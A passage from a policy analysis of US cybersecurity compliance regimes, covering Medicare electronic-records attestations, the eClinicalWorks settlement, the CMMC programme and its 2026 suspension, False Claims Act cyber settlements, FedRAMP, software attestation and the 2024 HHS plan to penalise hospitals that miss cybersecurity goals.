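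Even the low end of that range would be costly for a programme that paid doctors an average of about $24,000 each. The inspector general recommended that CMS check a random sample of attestations. CMS partly agreed, but said it already audited providers it considered risky. The inspector general replied that those audits were missing the kind of error the random sample had found.

Hospitals did much better in the inspector general's later audit, which covered $10.8 billion in payments from 2013 to 2017. Of 99 sampled payments, 50 were wrong, but the errors were small, and the auditors estimated that they totalled $93.6 million, under 1% of the money. The errors arose in calculating the amounts. For example, Medicare's contractors had not checked all the hospitals' cost figures, and CMS had left labour and delivery services out of its formula. The small total shows that Medicare paid hospitals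 roughly the right amount overall, but it is little evidence of whether their attestations were true.

### The security risk analysis

One of the 15 core measures dealt with security. Doctors had to conduct or review a security risk analysis, a search for ways patient data could leak or become unavailable, and then correct the weaknesses it revealed. US health privacy rules already required such an analysis, but HITECH added a financial reason to do it. Doctors had to meet every core measure in stage 1, so a doctor who skipped this one was not entitled to any of that year's bonus.

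For this measure, CMS relied on doctors' own statements that they had complied. Six of the 100 doctors in the inspector general's sample could not produce a risk analysis, the most common gap in the audit. All six had attested to having done one, and CMS had paid them. If CMS had asked for a copy before paying, it would have caught these cases, but it still would not have known whether the analyses it received were any good.

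Judging their quality would be harder, because the measure requires providers to make security updates "as necessary" and does not list particular controls. This lets a rural clinic and a large teaching hospital address different risks, but both can truthfully attest while having very different levels of protection.

CMS's payment rule for fiscal 2026 strengthened the measure by requiring hospitals to attest, starting with the 2026 reporting period, that they have also managed the risks they identified. Hospitals still report on themselves, so they can be held accountable for more misstatements, but CMS has no new way to detect them. CMS's list of changes for fiscal 2027 does not include this measure. The health department's 2024 plan to penalise hospitals for lacking specific cybersecurity practices would have gone much further.

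### How certification reaches software vendors

Medicare has no contract with the companies that sell record systems, but hospitals and doctors need certified software to earn the bonuses and avoid the penalties, so a vendor without certification would struggle to sell to them. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, therefore doesn't need flow-down clauses, which would make hospitals and doctors pass its requirements on to vendors.

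To get certification, a vendor must attest that its product meets the government's criteria and then pass tests by an accredited outside body. This is stronger proof than Medicare asked of doctors, but a vendor can still cheat. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, one of the largest vendors, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, certified software had to be able to retrieve any drug code from a complete database. The government alleged that eClinicalWorks had instead typed the 16 codes needed for the test directly into its software. It also alleged that the product kept an inaccurate log of users' actions and sometimes failed to check reliably for dangerous drug interactions, and that the company paid customers to promote the product. The parties settled without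 a finding of liability.

The alleged trick depended on the vendor knowing in advance which codes the test would use. A tester who drew codes at random from the full database would have been much harder to fool. Outside assessment is more reliable than attestation only if the supplier can't pass by preparing for the test alone.

The settlement also shows how the Act can reach a company that never bills the government. Doctors using the software had claimed bonuses for using a properly certified system, and the government argued that eClinicalWorks had caused those claims to be false. Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency, brought the suit and received about $30 million, or 19% of the settlement. A whistleblower lawyer quoted in Healthcare Dive said this was the first time the government had held a records vendor accountable for failing to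 meet federal standards.

Three founders were jointly liable with the company for almost the whole sum, and three other employees paid between $15,000 and $50,000 each. For five years the company also had to let an outside organisation review its software quality controls and report on them twice a year. It had to give customers free updates and transfer their data to another vendor without charge if they wanted to leave. The transfer requirement mattered because customers can't easily punish a bad vendor if they can't move their records.

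### What the October 2026 rule removed and kept

In October 2026 ONC finished a rule that reduces what vendors must do to stay certified. The office had proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the 60 criteria then in effect and revise seven, but the final rule removes only 14, revises seven and keeps 39, according to an analysis in the National Law Review. The rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, and most of the changes apply from 1 January 2027. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT* (Landi, 2026) reports that the health department projects the rule will save $1.5 billion in compliance costs.

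Many of the removed criteria cover functions that are already common, such as recording a patient's family health history. ONC argues that vendors will keep these functions without a requirement because customers expect them. The argument is plausible for features doctors use every day, but weaker for safeguards that customers rarely notice until something goes wrong. ONC kept the privacy and security criteria it had proposed to remove and said it would reconsider them in a future rule.

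The rule also requires less proof from vendors. They no longer have to submit plans for testing their products in real use, and they must report test results only for certain interfaces that other software connects through. They now attest that they meet the criterion on designing software to prevent user errors, instead of testing and reporting. They no longer have to meet the certification requirements on managing the risks of decision-support tools, including tools that make predictions about patients. These changes save money, but they move part of the programme back towards the kind of self-reporting that had failed with doctors.

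Payment rules can also preserve a certification requirement. ONC had planned to drop the criterion for listing a patient's implanted devices. CMS then added a measure for fiscal 2027 that depends on that list, and ONC kept the criterion. In the same payment rule, CMS removed hospitals' attestations about government reviews and surveillance of certified products.

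## Defence, cloud and software suppliers: from self-declared security to certification, 2010–2026

The US Defense Department also relied on suppliers' own statements about their security, but by 2020 had decided this was not enough. It built a programme under which outside assessors would check many of its contractors from 10 November 2026. In July 2026 it suspended that step. Contractors must still implement the same security measures, but for now the department mostly relies on their own statements again.

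### A duty without a check

Contractors hold a lot of sensitive but unclassified government information, such as technical drawings and specifications. Agencies used to label and protect it in their own ways. In November 2010 President Obama signed an executive order that put it into a single category, controlled unclassified information (CUI). The order dealt with how agencies handle information, but Tillipman traces today's security regime for defence contractors to it.

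In 2015 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published a list of security controls for companies that keep such information on their own computers. The version that defence contracts now use, NIST SP 800-171 Revision 2, has 110 controls. They cover, for example, who can log in, how the company monitors its systems and what it does after a break-in.

Contractors did not have to follow the list until the Defense Department wrote it into their contracts. The department's clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave them until the end of 2017 to put the controls in place. It also requires them to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight's alert *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, and to pass the same terms on to subcontractors that handle the information. The department did not offer contractors an early bonus like the one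 Medicare had paid hospitals.

The department also asked contractors for little proof. They accepted the clause by signing the contract and then judged their own compliance. In late 2020 the department began to require contractors to post a score to a government database. A firm scores 110 if it has every control in place and loses one, three or five points for most of the controls it lacks, so a very weak firm can score well below zero. A buyer learns more from a score than from a yes or no, but the contractor still calculates it.

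By then, the Pentagon's inspector general had shown that the clause achieved little without checks. In 2019, auditors examining contractors' networks found firms that did not consistently use a second factor at login, enforce strong passwords or fix known vulnerabilities. These measures are inexpensive and familiar, and all the firms had agreed to them by contract. The auditors also faulted the department because its contracting offices had no process for verifying that contractors met the standard. In 2023 the inspector general summarised five audits from the previous five years and reported the same failure to verify.

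The auditors visited few firms, so their work is more useful for explaining how attestation failed than for estimating how often it did. The 2022 survey of defence suppliers, in which only 13% met the minimum, is a better guide to the failure rate.

### Three levels and four phases

The US Department of Defense introduced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020. The first version had five levels and would have required an outside assessment of every contractor, even those holding nothing more sensitive than routine contract paperwork. In 2021 the department cut the levels to three and let more firms assess themselves, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*.

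| Level | What the contractor holds | What it must have in place | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, meaning non-public information provided or generated under a contract | Basic safeguards, such as limiting access to authorised users and blocking malicious code | The contractor |
| 2 | CUI | All 110 controls in NIST SP 800-171 | The contractor or an accredited outside assessor, depending on the contract |
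| 3 | CUI that needs protection from advanced attackers | The Level 2 controls plus further protections from NIST SP 800-172 | A government assessment centre |

Earlier contract clauses already required almost all the security measures in CMMC Levels 1 and 2, so the programme mainly added a requirement to prove compliance. It is a little less strict than the card industry's pass-or-fail standard. A contractor that reaches at least 80% of the maximum Level 2 score can get a conditional certificate if the missing controls are minor, and then has 180 days to implement them.

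The department took five years to turn the plan into contract terms. It needed one rule to set up the programme and another to let its buyers put the requirement into contracts. According to the Federal Register (2025), the department proposed the programme rule in December 2023 and finished it in October 2024, and it proposed the contract rule in August 2024 and finished it in September 2025. Tillipman attributes much of the delay, and the narrowing, to pressure from industry.

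The contract rule started a schedule of four phases, which are easy to confuse with the three levels.

| Phase | Planned start | What applicable contracts would require | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessment at Level 1 or 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside certification at Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 2027 | Government assessment at Level 3 | Suspended |
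| 4 | 2028 | All CMMC requirements | Suspended |

Contractors therefore had a year of compulsory self-assessment before most of them would need an outside assessment. During that year, the department's buyers could already ask for one case by case, according to Mondaq's *Department Of War Immediately Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*. A contractor that expected to bid for sensitive work had a reason to get certified early.

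### Too few assessors

The department leaves accreditation of the assessors to The Cyber AB, a nonprofit organisation, which had authorised 92 assessor firms by December 2025. About 80,000 contractors needed Level 2 certification. *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout* (Smith, 2026) reports these figures from a study by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress. The office found that the department had not systematically planned for outside factors that could stall the programme, above all a lack of certified assessors.

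There are about 870 contractors for each assessor firm. A certificate lasts three years, so each firm would have to complete around 290 assessments a year, more than one every working day.

The department expected to build up to that slowly. A comment on its paperwork estimates, republished by OMB.report, quotes a figure of 10,942 Level 2 certification assessments a year at about 526 hours each, though the commenter complained that this did not match the department's own table in the proposed rule. The figure works out to roughly 119 assessments a year for each of the 92 firms, which is more plausible but still a lot. At that pace, reaching 80,000 contractors would take more than seven years, and the earliest certificates would expire long before then.

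A shortage of assessors weakens a pass-or-fail requirement even when the requirement is sound. If a compliant machine shop cannot get an assessment appointment before the bidding deadline, the department loses a good bidder and learns nothing about the shop's security. It then has to choose between accepting fewer bids and granting a waiver, and contractors who expect waivers have less reason to hurry to get certified.

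### What small firms would have paid

The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that represents small firms, supplied the numbers behind the suspension. Its head, Kelly Loeffler, said CMMC affected more than 100,000 small businesses and compliance cost "as much as $600,000", according to GovConWire.

Those two figures cover different sets of firms. Only about 80,000 contractors of any size needed Level 2, so at least 20,000 of the small businesses must have been at Level 1, where a firm checks its own basic safeguards. The $600,000 is also the top of a range. Lyndon Lattie, whose company SmartCert has five people, told a House subcommittee in November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for a Level 2 assessment, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports. That price, almost $40,000 per person, included the preparation,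 the assessor and any repairs needed to pass.

The Pentagon's estimate of about $37,000 a year was much lower because it left out the cost of the security controls. The department reasoned that contractors had been required to have these controls since 2017, so their cost was not due to CMMC. Firms that had never installed them faced the full cost at once and attributed all of it to CMMC.

The department's reasoning was sound as accounting but less helpful to a five-person company deciding whether to bid, which has to pay whatever the rule is called. By July 2026 the department had stopped making the argument. In a press release, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, blamed CMMC for "prohibitive compliance costs" and for driving innovative companies out of the defence industry.

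The department's own evidence supports its older position better than its newer one. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, a security company that sells CMMC services, describes a Federal News Network investigation of internal summaries covering 997 responses from industry and others. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and not knowing which information they had to protect. Some also mentioned assessors' fees, but most of the costs they complained about come from the controls, which the department has kept.

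Suspending outside assessment barely changes the cost of the security controls and mainly lowers the chance that a supplier without them is caught. By the department's estimates, an honest firm with every control in place saves about $22,700 a year, the difference in cost between an outside assessment and a self-assessment. A firm that has skipped the controls and posts a false score also saves the cost of the controls. The savings are therefore largest for suppliers that have implemented the fewest controls, although some honest small firms will also stay in the market because they no longer have to wait for an assessor.

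### The suspension

On 13 July 2026 the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, halted the move to Phase 2. A companion memo from Michael Duffey, who oversees purchasing, told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from open solicitations, and from existing contracts at the next option period or administrative change, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). During the suspension the department's buyers also may not require a Level 2 outside assessment or a Level 3 assessment, even in the individual cases that Phase 1 had allowed, as National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* explains.

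The department kept the self-assessments, the duty to protect information and a limited number of assessments by its own staff. It also gave a new task force 60 days to recommend "realistic, scalable security measures" (quoted in McGuireWoods, 2026). It asked industry for comments, including on which controls improve security and which mostly add cost (National Law Review, *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation*).

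More than 1,100 responses arrived, totalling over 10,000 pages. Davies said that over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). This is weak evidence of what contractors as a whole wanted, because people who dislike a rule are more likely to write in. DefenseScoop also quotes Davies as saying that some responses came from groups, so a single response could represent many affected firms or none.

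The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), whose members sold the government more than $170 billion of goods and services in fiscal 2025, backed the suspension. The Cyber AB, which would lose its purpose without outside assessments, called the programme's private, industry-led approach "the converse of bureaucracy", but accepted that the programme needed to cut duplicate paperwork and inconsistent interpretations of the controls.

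Davies also objected that CMMC relies too much on checks at a single point in time, and the card industry's lapses between annual audits support her. But a self-assessment is also a check at a single point in time, done by someone with a stake in the result. Dropping the assessor would therefore not address her objection, though continuous monitoring would.

A further memo on 3 September confirmed the removal of outside assessments. In October the task force set out possible changes, which Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) describes as short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, they include clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, new deadlines for fixing gaps and a narrower restart of Phase 2. The department had approved none of these when Hive Systems wrote at the end of October, and Phase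 2 did not begin on 10 November.

Witnesses at the House hearing on 18 November wanted the department to start by marking CUI more carefully. When it marks CUI carelessly, a contractor may have to secure a whole package of documents because a few pages are sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she cannot remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing before sending it to a subcontractor for heat treatment, because the subcontractor needs them to do the work. If the subcontractor can't meet the security terms, she may lose it as a supplier.

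Lattie said the task force considered clearer marking the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. He and another witness also proposed secure online workspaces where small suppliers could use sensitive files without storing them. Clearer marking and shared workspaces would both lower the cost of complying without making it easier to cheat. Giddens warned that a workspace would not be enough for machinists, who still need printed drawings on the shop floor.

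Some of the pressure to get certified now comes from other companies. Redspin, which carries out CMMC assessments, surveyed contractors in the summer of 2026. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports that 78.2% of respondents were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2, while 21.9% had delayed or slowed down. Among main contractors, 23.3% said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5% had not decided.

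Redspin sells the service that its respondents said they valued, and firms interested in certification are more likely to answer such a survey. It also surveyed them within weeks of the suspension, when many had already paid for most of the work. The finding that fewer than a quarter of main contractors had relaxed their terms is more telling. A main contractor can still demand certificates by private contract, as the card networks did with merchants, but it has less reason to if its own customer no longer requires them.

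### What suppliers paid for false statements

With the assessors gone, the department depends more on the False Claims Act. Contractors still post scores and sign a yearly affirmation, and NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a paper for defence suppliers, argues that the accuracy of these statements now carries more of the programme's weight. The Justice Department began a Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative in 2021 to pursue false statements of this kind. Its main settlements with defence suppliers and research universities are these:

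| Supplier | Settled | Amount | What the government alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | July 2022 | $9 million | Misrepresented its compliance with security terms in order to win contracts |
| Penn State University | October 2024 | $1.25 million | Lacked required controls and misstated when it would have them in place |
| MORSECORP | March 2025 | $4.6 million | Posted a score of 104 and left it uncorrected after a consultant put the score at −142 |
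| Raytheon and Nightwing | May 2025 | $8.4 million | Used a system without the required controls or security plan on 29 contracts and subcontracts |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation | September 2025 | $875,000 | Posted a score of 98 that did not describe any system used for the defence work |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | November 2026 | $13 million | Lacked security plans and controls, and submitted inaccurate assessments |

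The MORSECORP case is the clearest example of how unreliable a self-assessed score can be. The company scored itself six points short of perfect, while the consultant scored it 246 points lower. In its settlement, the company accepted responsibility for the facts, including leaving the score uncorrected. According to the government, it corrected the posted score only after receiving a subpoena.

The ILC companies make aerospace equipment and worked for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports allegations covering January 2018 to October 2024. For long stretches the companies allegedly had no proper security plan, the document that describes a firm's systems and how it protects them. They also allegedly kept engineering files with a cloud provider without making sure that it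 met the required standard. The government did not allege that anyone had broken in. The settlement came a week before Phase 2 would have started, and it showed that contractors still risked liability for false statements despite the suspension.

Whistleblowers brought all five of the earlier cases, and most of them had worked in security or technical jobs where they could see that the network did not match the paperwork. The Act is therefore a useful check on large firms and universities, but much less of one on a five-person company like Lattie's, where the person who signs the affirmation may be the only one who knows whether it is true. Outside assessment would have mattered most for suppliers of that size, which also found it hardest to afford.

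A defendant can also use the Supreme Court's *Escobar* decision to argue that the government knew about the breach and paid anyway. Aerojet made a similar argument, that the Defense Department knew contractors often fell short. In 2019 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case because the whistleblower alleged that the company had disclosed only part of its shortcomings. Future defendants may quote the department's complaints in a press release about CMMC's "bureaucratic burdens", but they will have to explain away the statement in the same release that contractors must still protect the information.

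### Cloud services: from guidance to statute

Cloud companies faced outside assessors much earlier, and the requirement lasted. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) began in 2011 as guidance from the White House budget office on how agencies should approve cloud services. A provider arranges for an accredited assessor to test its service against a common set of controls, which are stricter for more sensitive data. Once one agency has authorised the service, others can reuse the security file.

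Tillipman describes how FedRAMP authorisation became a requirement in practice before any statute imposed it. Agencies lacked the skill or time to judge each cloud service, so they looked for the authorisation, and providers without one struggled to sell to them. Congress wrote the programme into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022, eleven years after it began.

The scheme now reaches companies with no federal customers. The defence clause requires a contractor that stores protected information in an outside cloud to choose a provider whose security is equivalent to FedRAMP's Moderate level, the standard that ILC allegedly ignored. A cloud company may therefore need to meet that standard to keep a manufacturer's business.

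FedRAMP has some advantages over CMMC. It covers hundreds of cloud services, while CMMC's Level 2 covers about 80,000 contractors, so FedRAMP needs far fewer assessors. A cloud provider can also spread the cost over every agency that buys the service, whereas a machine shop with one defence contract has no other defence contracts to spread it over. Agencies that rely on an existing FedRAMP authorisation also avoid most of a security review. A contracting officer who requires a CMMC certificate may get a safer supplier, but also gets fewer bids and a slower purchase.

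### Software: an attestation that the government withdrew

The government's effort to secure the software it buys moved in the opposite direction. In 2020 attackers, whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence, hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds and used it to enter the networks of several federal agencies. President Biden responded with an executive order in May 2021. In September 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose producer had attested to following NIST's secure development practices, such as protecting the systems where programmers build the code and checking it for known vulnerabilities.

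The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the common form in March 2024, and agencies began to collect it that summer. The form required a company executive's signature but not an outside assessment, although a producer could submit one instead of its own statement. For most products, agencies had little more than a signature, as the Defense Department had with its contractors before CMMC.

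In January 2025, his last month in office, President Biden issued an executive order that called for software producers to submit evidence with their attestations and for CISA to verify some of them. President Trump removed those provisions in June 2025, before they had taken effect. In January 2026 the budget office withdrew the government-wide requirement for the attestation itself and left each agency to decide what assurance it needed. Agencies may still ask for the form.

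In both reversals, the government cancelled the plan to verify suppliers' claims first. With software, it dropped the attestation seven months later. With CMMC, it has so far cancelled only the checks. The checks probably went first because suppliers object to them most. A supplier that has done nothing can sign an attestation for about the same cost as an honest one, and starts to pay more only when its claims are verified.

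These cases count against part of Tillipman's argument. She uses FedRAMP and CMMC to show how federal security frameworks turn from policy into requirements, expects AI testing to follow the same pattern, and writes that such frameworks "outlast the administrations that create them." CMMC did survive two changes of president. But three weeks after her article appeared on 23 June 2026, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, CMMC's central step, under the same administration that had put CMMC into contracts ten months earlier.

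The legal form of each requirement helps to explain how easily the government could undo it. The software attestation rested on an executive order and budget office memos, so a new memo could end it. FedRAMP is in a statute, which only Congress can repeal. CMMC lies between them. Its two rules are still in force, but the department controlled the pace of the rollout and could halt it in one day with two memos. It could restart Phase 2 in much the same way, although contractors that spent money to be ready for November 2026 may be slower to believe the next date.

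## The 2024 plan to tie hospital payments to cybersecurity goals

In December 2023 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to improve hospitals' cybersecurity by offering them money first and later penalising those that fell behind, much as Medicare had done to spread electronic records. Unlike the Defense Department, which had written security terms into contracts on its own authority, HHS needed Congress to fund the grants and approve the new penalties. It could add some requirements itself by regulation.

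### Why HHS wanted more than voluntary goals

HHS outlined the plan in a concept paper, *Health Care Sector Cybersecurity* (2023). The department would publish voluntary goals, help hospitals pay to meet them, strengthen enforcement, and expand its "one-stop shop" for hospitals seeking help. HealthITSecurity's *HHS Unveils Healthcare Cybersecurity Strategy* quotes the department's view that "funding and voluntary goals alone will not drive" the change in behaviour the sector needed. According to Industrial Cyber's *New HHS concept paper outlines cybersecurity strategy for healthcare sector*, HHS would ask Congress for money to support hospitals' investments and, in the long term, for the power to impose financial consequences on hospitals.

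The evidence that voluntary effort had failed was mostly indirect. The Office of Management and Budget's budget chapter *Department of Health and Human Services* later cited a 95% rise in large health data breaches between 2018 and 2022. That rise could reflect more attackers rather than weaker hospital security, and HHS had not yet published any goals for hospitals to follow. Evidence from defence suppliers better supports the department's view, because many of them skipped inexpensive controls even after agreeing to them by contract.

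Hospitals also have an economic reason to spend too little on security. A hospital pays for all of its own defences, but others bear part of the harm from a successful attack, including patients whose treatment is delayed and neighbouring hospitals that take in diverted ambulances. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a newsletter from a group that shares information about cyber threats, reports that HHS was concerned about hospitals' lack of incentives to make security a priority. A payment penalty can supply part of that incentive.

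### The twenty goals

HHS published its Cybersecurity Performance Goals (CPGs) in January 2024. It based them partly on a list for all industries that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had released the year before. The law firm summary *HHS Health Care Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (Mintz, 2024) names all twenty, given here in plainer words:

| Group | Goals |
|---|---|
| Essential | Fix known vulnerabilities; secure email; use multifactor authentication; give basic security training; use strong encryption; cancel the logins of people who leave; prepare a basic plan for incidents; give each user a unique login; separate ordinary accounts from administrators' accounts; set security requirements for vendors |
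| Enhanced | Keep an inventory of equipment and software; have a process for vulnerabilities in vendors' products; have a process for vendors to report incidents; test security; correct the weaknesses found; detect and respond to attackers' known methods; segment the network; collect system logs centrally; plan centrally for incidents; manage how systems are configured |

Multifactor authentication requires users to prove their identity with something in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone. If a fake email tricks a nurse into revealing her password, the thief still can't log in without the code. The measure is familiar and fairly easy to check, but Mintz notes that the current federal security rule for health data does not expressly require it.

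Network segmentation divides a hospital's network into zones and controls the traffic between them. Without it, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, could spread from a computer in the billing office to scanners and drug pumps. Segmentation takes more work than adding a second login factor because the hospital has to know what equipment it owns and which devices need to communicate. Old medical devices make segmentation harder but also more valuable, because the hospital can isolate them even if it can't update their software.

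Multifactor authentication makes it harder for attackers to get into a hospital's systems, and segmentation limits the damage if they do. In a leaflet on the goals, HHS (2024) said this layering was deliberate and linked the goals to the common attack methods it had identified in a 2023 study of hospitals.

The essential goal on vendors works like a flow-down clause. Hospitals depend on outside companies for billing, records and equipment, and Medicare has no contract with most of them. If Medicare required hospitals to meet this goal, they would have to pass security terms on to their vendors. A large hospital chain could probably insist on those terms, but a small hospital that depends on one records company might have to accept whatever it offered.

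Some of the goals are much harder to assess than they sound. HHS matched each goal to more detailed standards from NIST. For "mitigate known vulnerabilities", Mintz lists seven outcomes and 24 controls, from scanning for weaknesses to managing mobile devices. A voluntary goal can be this broad, but before Medicare could fairly cut a payment over it, HHS would have to decide how many of those controls a hospital needs, on which machines, and how quickly it must fix a flaw. A strict pass-or-fail test would also repeat the card industry's experience, in which firms with more than 95% of their controls in place still failed.

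HHS was open about its intention to make the goals compulsory. When it released them, Deputy Secretary Andrea Palm said the department was looking to propose "new enforceable cybersecurity standards", according to America's Essential Hospitals' *ASPR Releases Voluntary Health Care Cybersecurity Goals*. A hospital that adopted the goals early would therefore be preparing for a likely requirement.

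### The schedule in the 2025 budget

President Biden's budget request of 11 March 2024 gave dates and amounts for the plan. The Office of Management and Budget's chapter on the health department described only the grants. HHS's Budget in Brief also included the penalties. *Highlights of the Administration's FY 2025 Budget* (2024), from HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, summarises the HHS document in detail. Fiscal years begin in the previous October, so fiscal 2029 would start in October 2028.

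| Fiscal years | Grants | Maximum penalty for most hospitals | Maximum penalty for critical access hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | $800 million for about 2,000 high-needs hospitals to adopt essential practices | None | None |
| 2029–2030 | $500 million for all hospitals to adopt enhanced practices | The whole market basket increase, for missing essential practices | 1% of payments |
| 2031 onwards | None | The whole market basket increase plus 1% of base payments, for missing essential or enhanced practices | 1% of payments |

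Medicare pays critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, according to their own costs, so they don't receive the yearly market basket increase and needed a separate rule. Their maximum penalty of 1% would include any penalty they already owed under the electronic records programme. A hospital already losing the full 1% under that programme would therefore lose nothing more for missing the cybersecurity goals.

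The summaries differ on whether the enhanced practices would become mandatory. HFMA writes that hospitals would have to comply with them from 2031, while Mintz writes that CMS could choose whether to make them compulsory, and which ones. If Mintz is right, a hospital planning its spending in 2024 could be fairly sure of the essential requirements but would have to guess which enhanced practices, if any, CMS would require.

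The grants were small, totaling $1.3 billion compared with the $21.8 billion that hospitals had received for electronic records. The $800 million for high-needs hospitals averages $400,000 each. If between 4,000 and 5,000 hospitals shared the $500 million for enhanced practices, each would get $100,000 to $125,000. The American Hospital Association (AHA) called the benefit to each hospital "extremely limited" in a statement to Congress, *Fiscal Year 2025 Department of Health and Human Services Budget* (2024).

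The money was to come from the Medicare Hospital Insurance Trust Fund, which pays for inpatient care. According to HFMA, the fund paid out about $410 billion in 2023, so the $800 million would have been roughly 0.2% of one year's spending. The size of the grants was more a political choice than a limit imposed by the fund.

HFMA also gives the official estimate of the plan's ten-year cost, $1.348 billion. That nearly equals the two grants combined, so the estimate seems to include little or no income from penalties. Officials may have expected nearly every hospital to comply, or left the penalties out because they could not predict them.

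### What one hospital stood to lose

A hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare base payments would lose $3.2 million a year if it forfeited the whole market basket increase, using the fiscal 2027 figure of 3.2%. From 2031, an additional cut of 1% of base payments would raise the maximum penalty to about $4.2 million a year. An average grant of $400,000 would cover less than seven weeks of the $3.2 million penalty.

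After the 2027 productivity adjustment of 0.9 points, a compliant hospital would receive $102.3 million in the following year. A hospital that lost the whole market basket increase would receive $99.1 million, less than the year before. The maximum penalty also changes with inflation. CMS set the market basket increase at 3.4% for fiscal 2025, so the maximum penalty would have been $3.4 million.

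In September 2024 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner introduced a version of the plan in the U.S. Senate's *Health Infrastructure Security and Accountability Act of 2024*. It kept both grants but made the penalties smaller and phased them in. In fiscal 2029, for example, a hospital without the essential practices would lose only a quarter of a percentage point. For the hospital in the example, with its base payments and the market basket increase held constant, the two plans compare as follows:

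| Fiscal year | Budget proposal, maximum penalty | Senate bill, penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | $3.2 million | $0.25 million |
| 2030 | $3.2 million | $0.75 million |
| 2031 | $4.2 million | $1.25 million |
| 2032 | $4.2 million | $1.75 million |
| 2033 | $4.2 million | $2.0 million |
| Five-year total | $19.0 million | $6.0 million |

Under the bill, each cut would apply for only one year and would not lower the starting point for later years, so a hospital that caught up would return to the normal rate. Hospitals that were behind would always have a reason to catch up, but a year or two of delay would also cost them less than if the cuts carried over.

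### What compliance cost the penalty would justify

Neither the budget chapter nor the AHA's statement gives the cost of meeting the goals. A hospital acting only to avoid the penalty would spend no more than the penalty itself. If Medicare were certain to impose the maximum penalty, the hospital in the example should be willing to spend up to $3.2 million a year on compliance in 2029 and 2030, and about $4.2 million a year after that.

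Much of the cost would come at the start, so the decision also depends on how long the hospital expects the penalties to last. Suppose compliance requires $5 million of new equipment and $1 million a year in running costs. Over five years that is $10 million, well below the $19 million in penalties under the budget proposal. But if the hospital expected Congress to repeal the penalties after two years, complying would cost $7 million and avoid $6.4 million in penalties, so doing nothing would be cheaper. Under the Senate bill, the penalties would be too small to justify the spending even over five years. The hospital might still comply, since an attack can cost it far more than a Medicare penalty.

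The grant would change this choice less than its size suggests. Under the Senate bill, high-needs hospitals would receive the money on request in 2027 and 2028 but would not have to attest until 2029 that they had adopted the practices. If a hospital could keep the grant without complying, the grant would give it no extra reason to comply. Paying in advance would still help hospitals that want to improve their security but lack the cash. Medicare could help those hospitals and preserve the incentive by paying early and recovering the money from hospitals that never adopted the practices.

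The maximum penalty also depends on Medicare knowing which hospitals have failed. The Senate bill relied on hospitals' attestations to identify them, as the records programme had. A hospital that admitted missing a goal would certainly be penalised, so the odds of detection matter only for a hospital willing to lie. If Medicare caught one false attestation in twenty, such a hospital's expected loss on a $3.2 million increase would be $160,000 a year. Triple damages under the False Claims Act would raise that to $480,000, if a court treated the $3.2 million as the government's loss.

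To address this weakness, a separate part of the bill would require hospitals to hire an independent auditor every year. Their chief executives and heads of information security would also have to sign and publish a statement of compliance. HHS could waive the audit where the burden clearly outweighed the benefit, so the smallest hospitals might still avoid it. That would leave the same gap as in defence contracting, among organisations too small to have many potential whistleblowers.

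### For which hospitals the threat was credible

A penalty based on a percentage of payments is largest for the biggest hospitals, but some security costs are no lower for small ones. A hospital with $10 million in base payments may need much the same monitoring service as one with $30 million. If compliance cost $1 million a year regardless of size, the largest penalty in 2029 would exceed the cost only for hospitals with base payments above about $31 million. From 2031, the extra 1% would lower that threshold to about $24 million.

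Critical access hospitals would face even less pressure. One with $10 million in Medicare payments would risk at most $100,000 a year. But because Medicare pays these hospitals according to their costs, it would normally reimburse its share of reasonable security spending. If Medicare patients accounted for 40% of the hospital's costs, a $150,000 security programme would cost it about $90,000 after reimbursement, slightly less than the maximum penalty.

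The threat was therefore strongest against large general hospitals with many Medicare patients and enough money to improve their security. Few could realistically give up those patients. A hospital that treats mostly privately insured patients would lose less, even if it held as much sensitive data.

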